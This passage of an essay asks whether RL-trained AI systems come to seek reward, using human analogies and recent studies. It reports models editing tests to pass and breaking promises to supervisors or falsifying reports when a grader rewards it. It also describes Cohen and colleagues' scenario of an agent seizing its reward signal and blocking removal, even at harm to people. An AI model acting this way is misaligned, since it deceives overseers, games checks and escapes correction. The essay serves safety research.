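Christiano rejects the inference because he thinks that processes other than learning from reward have a massive effect on what people want. In a separate online exchange, another critic worked out how little the human evidence might be worth. Let C be the observation that people care about things in the outside world. Bayes' rule compares two hypotheses, that RL agents usually end up pursuing other goals and that they usually end up pursuing reward:

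new odds = old odds × P(C | other goals) / P(C | reward)

Learning that people care about the outside world (C) multiplies the odds in favour of "other goals" by P(C | other goals) / P(C | reward). The denominator is the probability that people would care about the outside world even if RL agents usually pursue reward. The numerator can't exceed 1, so if the denominator is 0.8, the odds rise by a factor of at most 1/0.8 = 1.25.

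The critic thought this probability was fairly high because evolution selected people for what they did in the world. Evolution could favour some kinds of RL over others and add other mechanisms. The critic therefore expected the odds to change by less than 10%.

A defender of the inference put the probability at about 0.2. An ancestor who cared only about the pleasant feelings of eating bread and watching a son grow up would still have eaten bread and raised a son, since that was the best way to get those feelings. Evolution would therefore have done little to remove such people. The critic asked whether this ancestor would die to save the child. The defender admitted that the ancestor probably would not, and counted this as modest evidence that evolution had selected for real concern.

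| P(C \| reward) | Largest possible change in the odds | A starting probability of 50% becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 times | 83% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 71% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 times | 56% |

The salt experiment favours a higher figure in the first column. The rats were drawn to a lever that had brought them only disgust, so evolution has given at least one mammal a way to acquire a motive it did not learn from past reward. The cells that control parenting in rodents are weaker evidence for the critic's view. If they work by making parenting rewarding, they don't explain why a parent would care about the child and not just the reward.

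The number of people who love their children adds little evidence about trained AI systems. These people all share one basic brain design, so they are closer to a single observation than to billions of independent ones.

### When the reward is slightly wrong

Christiano also questioned whether Turner's explanation for why most people don't pursue cocaine, that they never try it, would apply to AI systems and reward. He argued that unless designers take extraordinary care, reward and the intended task differ even in ordinary training, so a system would encounter the difference without seeking it out.

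Suppose people rate a chatbot's answers, giving plain answers 0.90 on average and answers tailored to their tastes 0.92. As a simplification, assume each round of training multiplies the odds of a tailored answer by 0.92/0.90, or about 1.022. If 1 answer in 1,000 is tailored at the start, half will be tailored after about 314 rounds. Long enough training can make a behavior common even when its advantage is too small for anyone to notice in a single answer.

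Byrnes agreed that a small advantage matters if other things are equal, but said they often aren't. For example, many training methods penalise large changes to a network, and this could favour the plain style even though it earns slightly less reward. The outcome then depends on the details of the algorithm, which human examples can't show.

### Evolution or a single lifetime

Turner's essay also argues from evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives) but did not produce people who pursue it as their goal. Christiano thought this was a much stronger argument for Turner's position.

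If training is like evolution, a training run corresponds to the history of a species and reward corresponds to fitness. A trained system should then have goals that went with a high score during training, and should keep them when circumstances change, just as people still enjoy sex when they use contraception. If training is instead like a lifetime, the training run corresponds to one person's upbringing and reward to a signal in the brain. The system should then become attached to whatever its experience connected with reward, as the child in Detroit did with his football team.

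Both comparisons suggest that a learner won't pursue the score itself, but our ancestors and most people today couldn't easily have done so. Nobody had a concept of genetic fitness until recently, and few people think about dopamine while eating. A language model's training data includes text about both subjects and about how companies train language models.

The comparisons can also lead to opposite predictions. A commenter asked Byrnes about an agent that likes raspberries but expects a high reward for getting blueberries. If the agent learns as it goes along, as people do, it should avoid blueberries because the reward would change what it wants, which is also why Nina refused the drug. If training instead keeps or discards whole policies according to their scores, the agent should collect blueberries so that its policy, including the taste for raspberries, survives. Byrnes compares this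 second case to a person with a gene for liking raspberries, who could get more raspberries eaten in the long run by having many descendants with the gene.

Like selection, RL on language models usually changes the network after an attempt is over, but it strengthens the particular steps in that attempt, as a brain might. If a model reasoned that it should get blueberries to protect its taste for raspberries, and then scored well, training would strengthen that reasoning too.

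Another reply to Turner is that a model-free algorithm can produce a system that tracks reward. If a network with no memory is trained to choose between two levers while the left one gives reward, it keeps pulling left after the reward moves to the right lever, until further training changes its weights. A second network receives a record of its past rewards, and the reward switches levers many times during its training. When the reward switches again, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times and then changes over, even if its weights are frozen. It has learned a procedure for finding reward, although the algorithm that trained it has no model of the levers.

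Evolution produced people who can plan, even though evolution itself can't. A model-free training method could similarly produce a network that plans, so Turner's later note restricting his essay to model-free methods doesn't settle how a network trained by those methods will behave.

### Differences between a life and a training run

A person's brain changes as they act, so each dose of a drug can make the next more tempting. But developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. If a released model found a way to give itself a high score, it would not get hooked, because nothing would strengthen the behaviour beyond that conversation. The danger of getting hooked arises mainly during training, when the model is much less free to refuse an experience than Nina was.

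Before RL begins, a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how this starting point affects the result of RL. One of its themes is "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which tendencies that are common at the start have more chances to earn reward and so become even more common. A model that starts out inclined to help its users may therefore finish RL in a different place from one inclined to ask how a test works. Babies also start with innate reactions, but these don't include attitudes toward being tested.

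Developers can inspect a model's behaviour, change the reward and train again, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes. Nobody can do the same to the part of a person's brainstem that responds to sugar. But evolution had a very long time to remove flaws from human rewards, while a company may base a model's reward on an automatic test written in an afternoon, and the model may even be able to edit the test file.

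A training run can also include far more attempts than a human life. Omar, exploring at random, would have had a one in 100 million chance of reaching the cocaine on each attempt. A company that ran a million attempts a day would expect to find it in about 100 days, and the discovery would update a single set of weights. People's failure to find strange sources of reward is therefore weak evidence that a system searching on this scale would also fail.

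### Agents that interfere with their own reward

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne defend the opposite of Turner's prediction in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits both the theory that reward depends on the number on the box and the theory that it depends on the number the camera reads. The agent can find out which is right by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

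Suppose the box normally shows 0.6 and γ is 0.99, so ordinary behaviour is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60. If the camera theory is right, the paper trick is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the box theory is right, the agent loses at most one step's reward and is left with 59.4. With a probability p for the camera theory, the test is worth

100p + 59.4(1 − p)

This exceeds 60 whenever p is above about 1.5%. After a successful test, the agent would want to keep the paper in place and stop anyone from removing it. Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to do this even when it harms people. Their argument assumes, among other things, that the agent loses little by experimenting and doesn't start out strongly favouring the box theory.

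The argument also assumes that training produces an agent that plans to maximise reward, which Turner doubts. Nina would reject the paper if she planned the same way but cared about how the world was going. Human behaviour gives some support to each side. People drink diet cola knowing it contains no sugar, which is rather like holding paper in front of the brain's sugar detector. But few would accept a pleasant illusion that their children were safe.

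Even if a trained agent has goals other than reward, those goals may not be good. In essays from 2025 and 2026, Byrnes argues that an AI system with brain-like RL would by default be callous, treating people as tools or obstacles. He thinks human kindness depends on unusual social drives, such as the proposed Approval Reward, and that a typical reward for profit or points includes nothing like them. If he is right, people are evidence that RL can produce kindness with the right reward function, but nobody yet knows how to write one.

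A comment under *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, describes a user who wants to be healthier and builds a powerful agent that gets reward for the user's heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent might seize control of its reward signal, leave the signal alone and force the user to exercise on pain of death, or suggest a sensible routine. If Turner's argument is correct, the agent is less likely to seize the signal, but that does not protect the user from being forced to exercise.

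### Teaching o3 what its grader wants

Researchers can now test AI systems directly instead of drawing conclusions about them from humans. The most detailed test is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It examines versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a single RL run that included no safety training.

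A grader is the automatic process that scores a model's outputs. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about which outputs the grader scores highly. A model that earns high scores without representing the grader doesn't count as reward-seeking, which is consistent with Turner's distinction between earning reward and aiming at it.

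The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented blog posts, memos and academic papers describing what the grader preferred. The documents didn't show AI models acting on those preferences, so the trained models had no example to imitate. The researchers didn't describe the preferences in the prompt because models often recognise such descriptions as tests. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

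Some of these preferences concerned harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression or a longer loop. If a model learns only that the grader likes compact code, it might start writing compact code because it infers that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred compact code and users preferred loops, and in the second copy's, the preferences were reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, defines the difference as

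grader gap = rate(grader prefers compact, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer compact)

where "rate" is how often the copy writes compact code. If the first copy does so 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the training had shifted that preference towards users without fully reversing it.

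The researchers took o3 at four stages of training and made 36 copies at each stage to cover different preferences and rival authorities. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew from the early stages to the late ones. Gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The growth in the grader gap was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

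Another experiment was about honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
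|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The documents didn't teach the late version to lie, because it already broke its promise at about the same 87% rate before it saw any of them. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. It then kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the same documents described leadership as wanting the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also produced a large gap in the late version and a small one in the early version.

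Højmark and colleagues then measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained by RL on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. On short tasks, the average grader gap for compact code was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. The invented documents hadn't mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

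### What the o3 results mean for Turner's argument

The results contradict a simple prediction from human examples, that a system trained on reward will end up with goals other than reward. They fit Turner's mechanism better, because under it reward would also strengthen thoughts about reward if those thoughts had led to it. A language model can reason about graders and what they will accept. If such reasoning leads to higher scores, training should make it more common. Højmark and colleagues did not trace which thoughts RL had strengthened, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

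Højmark and colleagues summarise evidence reported by Anthropic that bears on this hypothesis. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts. Unspoken reasoning about graders grew during the training of Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation was therefore helping the model to score well, as the hypothesis requires.

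The o3 versions did what they had learned the grader would reward, but they didn't seize control of the score in these tests, so none of this amounts to the wireheading that Cohen and colleagues predict. The method also can't distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, as the agent with the raspberries might. Similarly, some students write what the examiner wants to read because they care about marks, and others because they want to become nurses, but their essays may look the same.

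The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the models had not been through the safety training that companies use before release. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in other ways. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project. Højmark and colleagues had needed many adjustments to get reliable results and warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Still, the failed replication is a reason not to assume that every RL run produces a reward-seeker.

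### Why varied training might matter

*Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, which might explain why some training runs produce reward-seekers and others don't. It uses a mathematical model in which a system can either reason about the grader or learn methods specific to each task. Unlike many task-specific methods, the habit of reasoning about the grader can carry over from one kind of task to another.

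The rule used for the chatbot's answers gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a system reasons about the grader in 1 attempt in 1,000, and these attempts succeed 1.5 times as often as the others for five rounds, after which the ordinary methods work just as well. With one kind of task, the odds of reasoning about the grader grow by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the system still does it in under 1% of attempts. With four kinds of task, if learning carries over completely between them, each round multiplies the odds by 1.5 four times. The odds then grow by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the system reasons about the grader in about 77% of its attempts.

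The conclusion depends on the initial advantage. If ordinary methods work just as well from the start, there may be nothing to spread. A commenter also pointed out that the model leaves out effort. If a system needs the task-specific skill anyway, reasoning about the grader as well may not be worthwhile. *Physics of RL* reports simulations, not experiments on real AI systems, and recommends building small language models in which researchers can set the advantage and measure the carry-over.

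Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses this problem by introducing Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper tests the framework across different RL pipelines and models. The researchers hope such measurements will provide common ground for testing arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

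The hypothesis in *Physics of RL* doesn't necessarily predict that people's varied lives would make them reward-seekers. A person can't usually get food, friendship and a degree by working out what one grader rewards, because the brain's rewards for them depend on different things and are hard to inspect. The nearest human equivalent of reward-seeking may be a concern for other people's approval, which is useful at school, at work and among friends. On Byrnes's account, that concern is partly innate, so finding it in many people wouldn't confirm the hypothesis.

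### How often models exploit their rewards

Other tests examine a related behaviour, reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how it is scored. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, tested language models in four games with hidden loopholes. One game let the model tamper with its reward, and another let it grade itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

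*Investigating reward hacking*, from the open-model research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. RL produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. In a separate experiment that trained models on examples of cheating, the gpt-oss family carried it over much more readily. Two families of language models can therefore react differently to similar training, although they resemble each other far more than either resembles a person.

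A model can hack its reward without seeking it, for example by learning to skip difficult tests without ever representing a grader. Some motives other than a desire for reward would also earn high scores. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of high-scoring motives and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, says current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that works only for the known tests, but calls the pattern "still somewhat incoherent", a description that would also fit many people.

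### Using the analogy carefully

The word "reward" causes some of the confusion because it suggests something pleasant that any sensible creature would want. "Drug" and "addiction" strengthen that impression. If engineers had called the number used in training an "update weight", fewer people would assume that a trained system must desire it. But the neutral name could also mislead by hiding the possibility that a system that reads about its own training might come to aim at the number.

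People can also become too confident that AI systems will or won't seek reward, depending on which human examples they choose. Reward-seeking looks unlikely if they consider the veterans who gave up heroin, but inevitable if they consider the woman who stimulated her brain all day. Herd complains that Turner's essay has confused the debate because its strong claims apply to simple model-free systems, not to the capable planners that worry him. Someone who relied on the refusal of cocaine would not have predicted o3's broken promises. Reasoning from addiction, they might have expected every RL run to have the same effect, but Olmo 3 apparently didn't show it.

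The analogy is more useful for suggesting experiments. In studies of payment, a reward's effect seemed to depend on what people took it to mean, and something similar may be true of language models. Developers using a technique called inoculation prompting tell a model during training that exploiting a flaw is acceptable in that setting, so that a rewarded exploit no longer conflicts with its instructions. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that this partly prevents cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour, though it can still have unwanted effects.

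Nina's refusal suggests another experiment. Researchers could give a model a preference, train it on documents describing one of two tasks as part of a process that would remove that preference, and then let it choose between the tasks. A model that behaved like Nina would avoid the task described in the documents. One that behaved like the agent protecting its taste for raspberries might accept the task and do whatever scored well. If the description made no difference, neither comparison would be much help in understanding that model.
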